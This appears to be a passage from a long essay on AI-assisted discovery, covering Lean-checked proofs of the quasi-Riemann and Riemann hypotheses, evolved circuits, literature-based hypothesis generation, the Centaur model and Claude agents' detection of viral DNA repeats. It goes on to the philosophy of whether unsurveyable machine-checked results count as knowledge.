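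This case comes closer than the Jacobian one to changing how specialists think. Specialists had been looking for weights with a property that turned out to be unnecessary. They dropped that requirement after seeing Claude's proof, although it was Lamzouri who showed them how to do without it. *Proportions of the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026), by others, refines his inequality and improves the bound slightly.

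### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis says that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above some fixed number less than 1. Until October 2026 nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. On 6 October OpenAI released a large collection of results from an internal model, including a proof of the hypothesis with a limit of 7/8. The proof covers the zeta function and two related families of functions.

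The limit determines how much the number of primes up to x can differ from the standard estimate. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a limit of 7/8 allows an error of about 10⁷⁰ when x is 10⁸⁰, while the Riemann hypothesis would reduce this to about 10⁴⁰.

People had posed this question long before, and the model supplied the argument and explained it in a 199-page paper. OpenAI also released a Lean version of the proof covering the zeta function and one of the two families. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026), which bounds a number related to the zeros, takes the 7/8 theorem as an explicit assumption because nobody had examined the proof or the Lean code while preparing the paper.

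Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime. But when researchers analyzed the proof, they found many familiar ideas. Keating said it used things that people "had toyed with" but perhaps hadn't had the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together.

Others worked with the result quickly, which supports his view. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) followed the same month with better limits. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026) reaches a weaker limit, 599/600, by another route. Its author had the idea, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof, and the author then improved it. Methods that specialists can adapt within weeks are unlikely to be far outside their framework, though AI tools probably also sped up the adaptation.

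### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, in a four-page note. According to Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann*, the note lists 20 steps dated from 6 October to 16 November. The first is an OpenAI announcement made the day the company released its quasi-Riemann proof.

The starting point was Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. His method limits the size of a set of points by finding a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at each of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a zero repeated ten times at every point of the set, the set has at most ten points.

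Stepanov's argument doesn't carry over directly to ordinary whole numbers, because it uses differentiation to check whether a polynomial has a repeated zero, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints extracts in which Alpöge recalls that he set out to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting, and steered the work towards a similar situation for the real problem. That led him and Claude to chains of *theta lifts*, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each link in the chain would stand in for one repetition of a zero.

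The length of the chain still had to be chosen. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested √X links, which is a thousand if X is a million. Alpöge thought this would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and then added, "And yet, what else could it be?"

Alpöge writes that there were tens of such steps and that near the end Claude "far outpaced" him. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he says in a footnote that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". Alpöge's is the main published account of who did what. He works for the company that makes Claude, but he still gives the human a good deal of credit. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, also thought Alpöge had played a central part,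 and compared the two to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

### What Lean confirmed

Alpöge released only the 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary proof. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* describes how Lean checks such code in two stages. A large program translates what a person or an AI system wrote, including any shortcuts, into a very simple logical language. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks the translation one step at a time. Bugs in the large program do little harm because the kernel will reject a bad translation, so only the kernel has to be correct.

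Even a perfect kernel confirms only that a formal statement follows from the axioms. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions on 12 November that people should ask about any proof checked in Lean: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. The statement is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, unless it is at −2, −4, −6 and so on, or at 1. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the library assigns one.

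An author who accidentally listed "the real part is 1/2" among the assumptions could prove the resulting statement in one line, and Lean would accept it. In this case, people other than Alpöge had written the statement before the proof existed, and experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed it.

Computers answered most of the remaining questions. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same file, and two programs confirmed that the theorem it proves is identical to Mathlib's. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, but that people have written versions of its kernel in several programming languages, which are unlikely to share a bug. Several of these versions accepted the proof, as did two checkers that have been formally proved, assuming ordinary set theory, never to accept a false proof. Andrew Sutherland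 of MIT found that the argument uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof on 21 November.

The chance of false acceptance is therefore tiny, and most of the remaining risk is in the definitions. If Mathlib had defined the zeta function wrongly, every checker would have accepted a theorem about a different function. One safeguard is to derive familiar consequences from the theorem and check that they are as expected. Root.cz reports that computer checks have confirmed some of the proof's consequences for the distribution of primes.

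The length of the code was a poor guide to the difficulty of the argument. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a version for readers with about 300,000 lines and another with about 76,000, less than half of one per cent of the original. According to Techno-Science (2026), Alpöge acknowledged that the first version contained many unnecessary developments. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the short version the next day.

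### Whether the proofs contain new ideas

Many mathematicians had expected that proving the Riemann hypothesis would take new mathematics. Tao said in a March 2026 interview quoted by Understanding AI that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unlinked areas. Only the first clearly requires new concepts, since a new connection may join areas that mathematicians already understand separately.

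The first expositions describe something more like a connection. With help from Claude and two other AI systems, Rubinstein has set out the argument in 15 steps. It links the distribution of primes to three established subjects:

- elliptic curves, such as the one given by y² = x³ − x,
- complex multiplication, an extra kind of symmetry that some of these curves have, and
- theta functions, which include the sum 1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + 2q⁹ + …, with the square numbers as exponents.

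A central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but cannot be large. For example, a whole number that is divisible by a million but smaller than a million in size must be zero. Stepanov's polynomials work similarly, with repeated zeros in place of divisibility and degree in place of size.

By 22 November Rubinstein's account was 265 pages long and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Two longer reconstructions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, also relied heavily on AI, and nobody has independently reviewed either in full. These expositions are therefore only moderate evidence about what the proof contains, like the Saturnian's reports of Plutonian.

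Experts who have commented so far are impressed but undecided about how much of the proof is new. In the days after the announcement, Keating thought that the proof used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann one. Maynard said that it was too early to tell how much of it was "theory-building" and how much relied on existing techniques. The certification refers to "the new ideas in this proof", though its signatories had checked the logic and were looking forward to having those ideas explained. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that no human understood the proof yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. The expositions of late November gave people much more information, but they mostly explain how the argument works and do not assess which parts are new.

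In every case, people had posed the question and accepted the test before the system began. Keller's conjecture dates from 1939 and Riemann's from 1859, and any mathematician would have agreed in advance that a valid proof or a working counterexample would settle them. The cases are therefore strong evidence that a loop can produce unforeseen results of the highest importance. They refute the claim that a loop can find only what its evaluators could already have argued for, but they leave open whether evaluators can get new concepts from a loop.

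The Lean code cannot settle that narrower dispute. It depends only on Mathlib, so every notion in the proof is defined from concepts people already had. But Hamilton also defined complex numbers from existing concepts, as pairs of real numbers, and √−1 was still a new concept for Cardano. By Cao and Yang's test, the long chain of theta lifts would count as a new concept if it shortened the proofs of many other theorems and allowed some to be proved for the first time. On 29 November Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider class of zeta functions, assuming three outside theorems. That is a start toward meeting the test, but these functions are closely related to the original.

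It would be more telling if mathematicians learned the idea and then used it on a problem it wasn't designed for. Lamzouri says the approach he found through Claude's August paper has given him ideas for related areas, which he hopes to develop. Nobody has yet had time to do the same with the Riemann proof.

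## Scientific findings judged by experiment

In November 2026 mathematicians could accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that, in Daniel Litt's judgement, no human yet understood, because the program Lean had checked it. Biologists, engineers and psychologists have no such program, so their discovery loops usually test results by measurement. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that checking a result is more complex and expensive in the life sciences than in mathematics.

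A measurement also supports less than a proof does. If bacteria die after a chemist adds a compound but survive in an identical dish without it, she has good evidence that the compound killed them. She has only weak evidence about other strains or doses, and none about the mechanism.

She also relies on accepted theory to interpret the result. To count the dead cells, for example, she may use a dye that enters only damaged ones, which means trusting the chemistry of the dye. Her prior framework is therefore part of the test, but the dye's chemistry has little to do with her hypothesis about the compound, so it is unlikely to bias the result towards what she expects. The reliance is a bigger problem when the test depends on the theory that a surprising result would overturn.

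### Circuits that evolved on a chip

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, ran a loop that tested circuits by how they behaved on a physical chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of simple logic cells that software can rewire. Thompson wanted a circuit that would distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. He allowed 100 cells and no clock, the regular pulse by which ordinary digital circuits keep time.

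A program generated 50 random designs, loaded each onto the chip, fed it the two tones and scored how much its output differed between them. It then made 50 new designs by combining and randomly altering the better ones. After about 5,000 rounds, which took two or three weeks, the chip separated the tones reliably. This was surprising because each cell reacts within billionths of a second, while one cycle of even the faster tone lasts a ten-thousandth of a second.

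Thompson then froze cells to see which ones mattered. Fewer than 40 did, and a few of those had no connected path to the output. By the rules of digital design these cells could not affect the result, yet the circuit worked worse when they were frozen. It also worked worse when he moved the design to another part of the same chip, or when the temperature went outside a range of about ten degrees.

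The test had shown that this circuit worked on this part of this chip, at about this temperature, but not why it worked or whether it would work on a second chip. A search that keeps whatever passes will exploit anything that helps, including accidental features of the test conditions. Thompson later scored designs on several chips held at different temperatures, which favoured circuits that did not depend on any one chip or temperature. In 1999 he and Paul Layzell published an analysis that explained much of the original circuit's behaviour.

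The design itself was unforeseen. The claim that the unconnected cells mattered is closer to an initially rejected result, since a digital engineer reading the diagram would probably have crossed them out. Thompson might not have, because he had deliberately dropped the usual design rules so that the search could use any physical property of the chip, and he expected surprises of that general kind.

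### Hypotheses that people were unlikely to reach

Thompson could score a candidate on his chip in seconds, but a drug may need years of trials. Evaluation is harder still for a hypothesis that scientists would not think of for decades, because there are no results to compare it with. Sourati and Evans (2023) faced this difficulty in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, where they modelled what scientists would discover and then used the model to look for hypotheses that scientists were unlikely to reach.

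They define a discovery narrowly, as the first published report that links a material to a property, such as a drug to a disease it treats. Their model is a network of papers, their authors, and the materials and properties that the papers mention. A simulated researcher starts from a property, jumps to a random paper that mentions it, picks a material or an author from that paper, jumps to another paper with the same material or author, and repeats the process. Scientists are likely to think of the materials it reaches often, because they have read about them or know somebody who has worked on them. If two fields have no authors in common, the simulated researcher rarely crosses from one to the other.

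Using only papers published before 2001, the model picked 50 candidate materials for each of three properties related to energy. On average, its picks matched later discoveries about twice as often as those of an earlier model that used only the text of abstracts. For COVID-19, with a cut-off in 2020, 36 to 38 per cent of the therapies it picked went into clinical trials within a year, compared with 10 per cent of the text model's picks. The model also ranked authors by how likely they were to report a new thermoelectric or ferroelectric material, and 40 per cent of the top 50 had done so a year later. But these figures mostly measure how well the model predicts what scientists will try, and a drug that enters a trial may still fail.

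To find hypotheses that people would miss, Sourati and Evans scored each candidate's plausibility, estimated from how closely the text of past papers associated it with the property being studied. They also scored its distance from the property through chains of papers and authors, and combined the two scores using a number β between −1 and 1. At −1 the model picks the candidates nearest to the people studying the property, at 0 it considers only plausibility, and at 1 it picks the farthest candidates regardless of plausibility. Moderate positive values give what they call "alien" hypotheses, plausible ones that few scientists are in a position to think of.

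The information scientist Don Swanson had done something similar by hand. One body of research linked Raynaud's disorder, in which fingers turn cold and numb, to thick blood, and another reported that fish oil makes blood less thick. No scientist was in a position to connect the two. Swanson proposed that fish oil might ease the symptoms, and later experiments supported the idea.

As Sourati and Evans expected, scientists were less likely to report the candidates with high β, and for most properties took longer to report the ones they did. But scientists may also ignore a candidate because it is bad. To check this without waiting for future research, Sourati and Evans scored the candidates with established theory, which they could do for about 45 per cent of the properties. For thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity, they used the *power factor*, a measure of electrical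 performance that physicists can calculate from quantum mechanics. For diseases, they measured how close a drug and a disease lie in a network of interacting proteins.

As β rose past zero, the share of candidates that scientists went on to find dropped sharply, but the average theoretical score did not fall until β reached about 0.4. Until then, it was higher than the average score of the discoveries scientists had published. The most promising values of β were between 0.2 and 0.3. Evans's explanation, in UChicago News' *Human-aware A.I. helps accelerate scientific discoveries, new research shows*, is that scientists gain influence when others use their ideas, so they work on topics close to those of their peers and exhaust the topics they share.

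This is evidence that the alien candidates were worth testing, but it is not enough to show that they work. A good thermoelectric needs a high power factor, but it must also conduct heat poorly. If two materials have the same power factor and one conducts heat ten times as well, its overall figure of merit is a tenth of the other's. Scientists may also have avoided some candidates for reasons that no score included, such as toxicity or the difficulty of making them.

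The scores also come from theory that specialists already accept, so the sceptic's point about tests is strongest here. Sourati and Evans call the scores conservative for this reason. A candidate that would work only if the theory were wrong gets a low score, so it could never pass this check. A chemist shown a high-scoring candidate and its calculation would probably have agreed that it deserved a test. Despite their name, the alien hypotheses are therefore unforeseen at most. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) grades them in much the same way, as the work of a "cultural alien" that is unfamiliar but understandable. It contrasts this with an imagined "cognitive" alien whose predictions no scientist could understand.

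### A model that found the gaps in a theory of choice

When a theory of human behaviour fails to predict a choice, the cause may be a flaw in the theory or just randomness in what people do. Psychologists need to tell these causes apart to know which failures are worth studying. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues did this using Centaur, a model they published in *Nature* in 2025.

Centaur is a language model trained further on the records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over ten million choices. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of people left out of the training better than psychologists' models did. Some critics objected that good predictions are no evidence that Centaur works like a human mind, but the method below does not require it to. If Centaur can predict a choice that a theory gets wrong, the choice was not random, and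 the theory has missed a pattern.

In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing which experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each one positively. Binz and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-R1 to describe what people were doing. It proposed that they pick the product with more positive ratings, and look to the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers turned this into a formula, which predicted choices better than the strategies in the literature but less well than Centaur, another language model.

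They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the formula missed. In these cases, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. If three mediocre experts like one product and the best expert likes the other, the formula always picks the first, but some people pick the second. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the new formula predicted choices about as well as Centaur.

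The new theory is an unforeseen result within existing concepts, since psychologists had used weighted averages for decades and could state and check the theory at once. It is also modest, covering only one kind of choice. A formula should fit a dataset better after researchers study its failures there and revise it, so new participants would give a stronger test. Centaur supplied no explanation, but people could still use its predictions to find out which of their own explanations was wrong.

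### Repeats in the DNA of viruses

Unlike Binz and colleagues, who knew which experiment they wanted to explain, biologists searching DNA databases often don't know what they are looking for. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe a weakness in the usual search method in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. A program collects relatives of known genes and sorts them by a fixed list of features, so an unusual feature that isn't on the list goes unnoticed unless an expert happens to look at the sequence. The databases hold billions of proteins, too many for experts to inspect each one.

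Yoon and colleagues work at Anthropic, which wanted to find out whether AI agents could do the search. The company's announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), says that biologists first noticed CRISPR as an unusual repeated sequence in bacterial DNA. CRISPR defends bacteria against viruses. The cell makes short pieces of RNA from the row of repeats, and these guide an enzyme to the DNA it should cut. Scientists have since turned CRISPR into a tool for editing genes.

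According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, the scientists asked for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They suggested looking for undescribed partner genes next to the enzymes but did not mention repeats. Nearly 950 agents worked for 21 hours on a database of 1.94 billion protein clusters and narrowed about 3,500 candidates to 20. One agent sent another to examine the DNA beside an unusual group of the enzymes. The second agent loaded the DNA as a plain string of the letters A, C, G and T and reported seeing an array of repeats. It then counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, compared them with known systems and wrote a report for the scientists.

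The system, which Anthropic named ART, consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 repeats. It occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports that biologists published the genome of one such virus in 2021 and identified the enzyme, but did not describe the repeats or the partner gene. Other laboratories studied related viruses over the next two years.

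Anthropic also tested how easily its models notice the repeats. When the DNA was in the request, the four most capable of seven models detected them in at least 90 per cent of attempts. When the DNA was in files and the models had analysis tools, the rate for one model fell to 32 per cent. In 39 per cent of those attempts, the model never read a stretch long enough to contain more than one repeat. Having the tools probably led it back to the kind of search that misses such repeats.

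Anyone with the sequence can confirm the repeats by counting them. There is much less evidence about what they do. Experiments and analyses led by people indicate that infected cells make a set of short RNAs from the row of repeats. In earlier measurements of one virus, these RNAs made up as much as 8 per cent of the viral RNA fifteen minutes after infection. But ART lacks the genes for CRISPR's cutting proteins, and its repeats are 120 to 220 letters apart, compared with about 30 in CRISPR. Yoon and colleagues had not yet shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does.

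Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company suspected a new mechanism for editing genes. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, replied in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the results demonstrate neither gene editing nor a mechanism. The resemblance to CRISPR is a good reason to investigate, but the comparison also interprets something unfamiliar through the most famous example the evaluators know.

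Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent doctoral graduate of the University of Copenhagen, said that unpublished work there described "essentially the same finding". Mestre had shared drafts and analyses with Claude through a private account. Mestre does not claim that Anthropic deliberately took the work, and thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more human knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic has said it did not train the model on users' transcripts. There is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

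Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. The first author used to work for Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. It is hard to know how much their expertise shaped the search. The prompt evidently did not lead the agents to the repeats, but experienced people chose the enzyme family and decided which report was worth months of laboratory work.

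The finding is unforeseen on either account of its origin. If Mestre is right, at least one group had already reached it with existing concepts. If he is wrong, a biologist who saw the sequence a day earlier could still have counted the repeats and agreed. The researchers who published the genome in 2021 overlooked the repeats but did not reject them, since nobody had pointed them out. In the same week, a team that included Stanford researchers reported using a model trained only on DNA to find similar arrays beside another family of enzymes. ART could still lead to a concept-extending result if it turns out to work in a way that nobody has conceived of, but nobody has yet done the experiments needed to show this.

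### Revealing a gap and bridging one

Thompson's program solved a problem that he had set, while Anthropic's agent noticed something nobody had asked about. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, treat these as two kinds of discovery. A *gap-bridging* discovery fills a hole that people had already defined. Their example is *Tiktaalik*, a fossil intermediate between fish and land animals, which palaeontologists found in the Canadian Arctic in 2004 after years of searching for such a creature. A *gap-revealing* discovery reveals something that existing knowledge cannot accommodate.

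In late 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a second-year doctoral student, was monitoring the paper chart from a new radio telescope when she noticed what she called "scruff" coming from one patch of sky. She could not explain it, and it might have been interference, an equipment fault or her own mistake. But she could tell that it differed from everything else on the chart, so she gathered more data and took it to her supervisor, Antony Hewish. The signal was a series of bursts that recurred at a fixed interval, and its source was the first known pulsar.

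Someone who has defined a gap usually has the concepts to judge whatever fills it, so discoveries that bridge a gap will tend to be unforeseen results. A discovery that reveals a gap is a better sign that the evaluator needs a new concept, but an anomaly can force people to change their beliefs about the world without giving them a concept that nobody had before. Bell Burnell could describe the signal she found in ordinary terms, as a burst about every 1.3 seconds from a fixed point among the stars. Astronomers eventually explained it as a rapidly spinning neutron star, and physicists had proposed neutron stars in the 1930s.

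The repeats beside the ART enzyme are also a gap that a loop has revealed, and nobody has closed it. Thompson's circuit solved the tone problem and also revealed something that the digital model of a chip leaves out.

### Whether an AI system can be a discoverer

The philosopher Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini (2025) argues that AI systems cannot make scientific discoveries. On her account, which Duede and Friedman quote, a finding counts as a discovery only if it is linked to or expresses the finder's competence in the field, and the finder has some insight into that competence. By this standard, the palaeontologists who worked out where to look for *Tiktaalik* made a scientific discovery, but the Chinese farmers who struck pieces of the Terracotta Army while digging a well in 1974 did not. With an AI system, it is hard to tell whether an output reflects competence or an accident of training,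 and Ganapini doubts that such systems can judge how far to trust themselves.

Duede and Friedman reply that Bell Burnell would fail both conditions. She could not explain what she had seen, and her only insight into her own judgement was that she did not know what to think. Yet it would be absurd to deny that she discovered the pulsar. They argue that she differs from the farmers because she investigated the oddity and so revealed a gap.

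Duede and Friedman credit an AI system with a discovery about the *online bin packing* problem because, they say, the researchers could not have made it alone. In this problem, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next arrives, using as few bins as possible. The researchers had a language model write packing rules as short programs. Another program counted the bins that each rule used, and the best rules went back to the model for improvement. After about a million rounds, this process produced a rule that people had not considered. The rule packs bins tightly while avoiding gaps too small to use.

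Bell Burnell is a less clear counterexample than they suggest. Spotting a faint oddity after reading a lot of chart paper takes skill, and knowing that you don't know what to think is a modest kind of reflection. Ganapini could count both as competence and keep her principles. But she would then find it harder to exclude AI systems, since the agent that found the ART repeats also spotted an oddity and followed it up. Her principles also allow a group to be the discoverer, and Anthropic's agents and biologists together were clearly competent in the field.

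Some scientists raised another objection with Duede and Friedman, that a discoverer needs the standing to present a finding to other scientists. Duede and Friedman concede that most AI systems lack this standing, but doubt that it is essential. Standing affects whether a finding is heard, not whether it is correct. Ignaz Semmelweis discovered in the nineteenth century that hand-washing reduced deaths from childbed fever, although his colleagues largely dismissed him.

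Calling an AI system a discoverer would not make its results better supported or take them further beyond the evaluator's concepts. But Duede and Friedman point out that competence is useful even if discovery does not require it, because a scientist who can explain why a finding matters helps others decide whether to spend time on it. In the ART search, the agents made most of those decisions themselves when they cut 3,500 candidates to 20. If a rejected candidate had an oddity as strange as Bell Burnell's scruff, and no agent thought it interesting, the biologists would have had no reason to look at it.

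## Whether a checked result that nobody understands is knowledge

Biologists can count the repeats beside the ART enzyme but don't know what the repeats do. In late November 2026, number theorists were in a similar position with the Riemann hypothesis. Computers had confirmed that it follows from the axioms, but nobody could yet explain why it is true. Whether such a result counts as knowledge depends on whether anyone has good reason to believe it and whether anyone has gained the understanding they were after. These two questions are easy to confuse.

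In mathematics, a checked result used to be one that somebody understood, because checking a proof required following its reasoning. In *Proof and Agreement in Mathematics*, Clarke-Doane calls an argument that shows why a claim must be true a "Platonic" proof, and one that a computer could check without knowing what the symbols mean an "Aristotelian" proof. Almost all the proofs that interest mathematicians are merely Platonic, but the Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis was merely Aristotelian when it first appeared.

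People are often justified in believing things they don't understand. Chuma and colleagues cite the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's example of a student who knows Pythagoras' theorem because an expert teacher told her, but doesn't understand why it holds or how to apply it. Most people would agree that she knows the theorem but still has more to learn about it.

### Relying on what we cannot check

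In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom had the skills to carry out every part of the experiment. Either each author knew the result without having all the evidence, or only the group knew it, or nobody did, though few people would accept the last option.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, defends machine-checked proofs in a similar way in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, so in Nguyen's view a formally verified machine proof is one more tool. A favourite precedent is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Mathematicians rely on its proof, although it fills thousands of pages and no one person has absorbed them all.

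The precedent is weaker than it looks. Many specialists wrote the classification, and at least one person understood each part and could answer questions about it. At first nobody, not even Alpöge, understood the parts of the Riemann proof that Claude worked out, so believing those parts can't be a matter of taking an expert's word. It is more like trusting a thermometer because you know roughly how it works and it has been right before.

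Lean is an excellent instrument for checking proofs because it is very unlikely to accept a false one. James Maynard told The New York Times that he was 98 or 99 per cent certain the proof was correct, according to Hindustan Times. That is probably more confidence than a careful referee has in a long paper written in English.

De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians value proofs because they give reasons that don't depend on testimony. A reader may trust her colleagues in practice, but in principle she can check the argument alone. How far she can do this with a formal proof depends on its length. At an optimistic ten seconds a line and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need about 24 years to read Alpöge's 17 million lines. Spot checks would not help much. If one line were wrong and she read a thousand at random, she would have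 about a 1 in 17,000 chance of finding it. The 76,000-line version that Anthropic published five days later proves the same theorem and would take her about five weeks to read, though she would still have to trust the library it rests on. The objection is therefore much stronger against the first version than against the second.

### The four-colour theorem

Philosophers debated this question almost fifty years ago, over the proof of the four-colour theorem. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. To prove it, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. They showed that this map must contain at least one of more than 1,400 arrangements of countries. For each arrangement, a computer confirmed that if a certain smaller map can be coloured with four colours, so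 can the original. The smaller map needs only four, because the original was the smallest that needed five. So the original also needs only four, which is a contradiction.

Appel and Haken's argument for the four-colour theorem took over a thousand hours of computer time, and nobody could repeat the computation by hand. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof must be convincing, formalisable and surveyable, where "surveyable" means that a person can go through all of it. Appel and Haken's argument was not surveyable. Mathematicians therefore had to deny that the theorem had a proof or change what they meant by "proof". If they accepted the argument, the theorem rested partly on something like an experiment.

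Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who learn to trust a genius named Simon. At first Simon proves theorems in the usual way. Later he announces that some proofs are too long to print but that he has checked them, and eventually the Martians accept results because "Simon says". Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, although we have better evidence that the computer is reliable.

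Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is how people find out that they have one, and has nothing to do with what makes it a proof. On this view, the computer gave mathematicians a new way of checking proofs but did not change the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in the same year that computer proofs introduced nothing new, because mathematicians had always used long calculations and so had always assumed, on empirical grounds, that whoever did the calculating was reliable. Clarke-Doane answers the worry that computers are physical devices and can fail by saying that mathematics was already fallible.

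The history of the theorem supports that answer. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof short enough for anyone to survey, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. In the early 1980s a student named Ulrich Schmidt found an error in the part of Appel and Haken's proof that people had checked by hand, and Appel and Haken repaired it. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a version that the proof checker Coq accepted. That left little reason to doubt the theorem, but there was still no short explanation of why four colours are enough.

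Tymoczko's worry applies more strongly to the Riemann proof. Appel and Haken devised the strategy themselves and gave the computer the cases, so any mathematician could follow the plan. Clarke-Doane defends such proofs by noting that understanding comes in degrees, and that people can still explain and vet a computer-assisted proof in ordinary language. On 20 November nobody could have done this for the Riemann proof beyond a sketch, because it contained ideas, as well as cases, that people couldn't follow. The defence gradually came to apply over the following days, as Rubinstein and others worked out the steps.

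### Opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulations, called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she does not know all the steps that matter to whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all.

The definition is useful because a discovery loop can be opaque in several places, and only some of them affect warrant. Nobody can say what in Claude's network led it to suggest a chain of √X theta lifts. This doesn't affect the warrant, because Lean would have accepted the same code whatever produced it. The proof was opaque to everyone at first and is becoming less so. The checker, on which the warrant depends, is small enough for experts to read.

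Now suppose that a trained model judges whether new drugs are toxic. The test itself is opaque, so chemists can rely only on its record. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that a good record can be enough to justify trust in a process nobody can follow. That seems right for drugs much like those in the record, but Karuturi and colleagues' work on learned evaluators suggests that they are least dependable for really novel drugs.

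Some mathematical truths may have no proof that a person could ever follow. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every statement, whether it is a theorem. If every theorem had a proof within some length limit that a computer could calculate from the length of the statement, a program could decide this by trying every text up to the limit. So whatever formula sets the limit, some theorems have only longer proofs. If an interesting statement were one of these, a machine might one day confirm it without anyone ever following the reasons. The Riemann hypothesis does not look like such a statement, given how far the code shrank in five days. Alpöge expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route.

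### What mathematicians want from a proof

People who object to calling machine-checked results an achievement rarely doubt that the results are true. Weatherall and Wolfson (2024), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that a correct proof can be worthless and an incorrect one valuable. A correct proof is worthless if nobody learns anything from the theorem. In Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates gives the example of a system that could prove that the square of a number divisible by 2 is divisible by 4, then that the square of a number divisible by 3 is divisible by 9, and so on for ever.

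A failed proof can also add to understanding. Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was wrong, but it contained a good technique, swapping the colours along a chain of neighbouring countries, which Appel and Haken relied on a century later.

Weatherall and Wolfson hold that the value of a proof lies in what people do to produce it, such as framing definitions and inventing techniques. They cite Yehuda Rav, who in 1999 imagined an oracle that could tell whether any mathematical statement was true. Rav thought the oracle would end mathematics, because mathematicians get their new concepts and methods from searching for proofs. Weatherall and Wolfson conclude that generating correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics.

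This goes a little too far. Many papers prove what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, and on 20 November their conclusions became theorems. Nobody needed to understand the proof for that to happen, because a theorem states exactly the conditions under which it applies. Weatherall and Wolfson could reply that people made the hypothesis matter, which is true, but the proof still contributed something.

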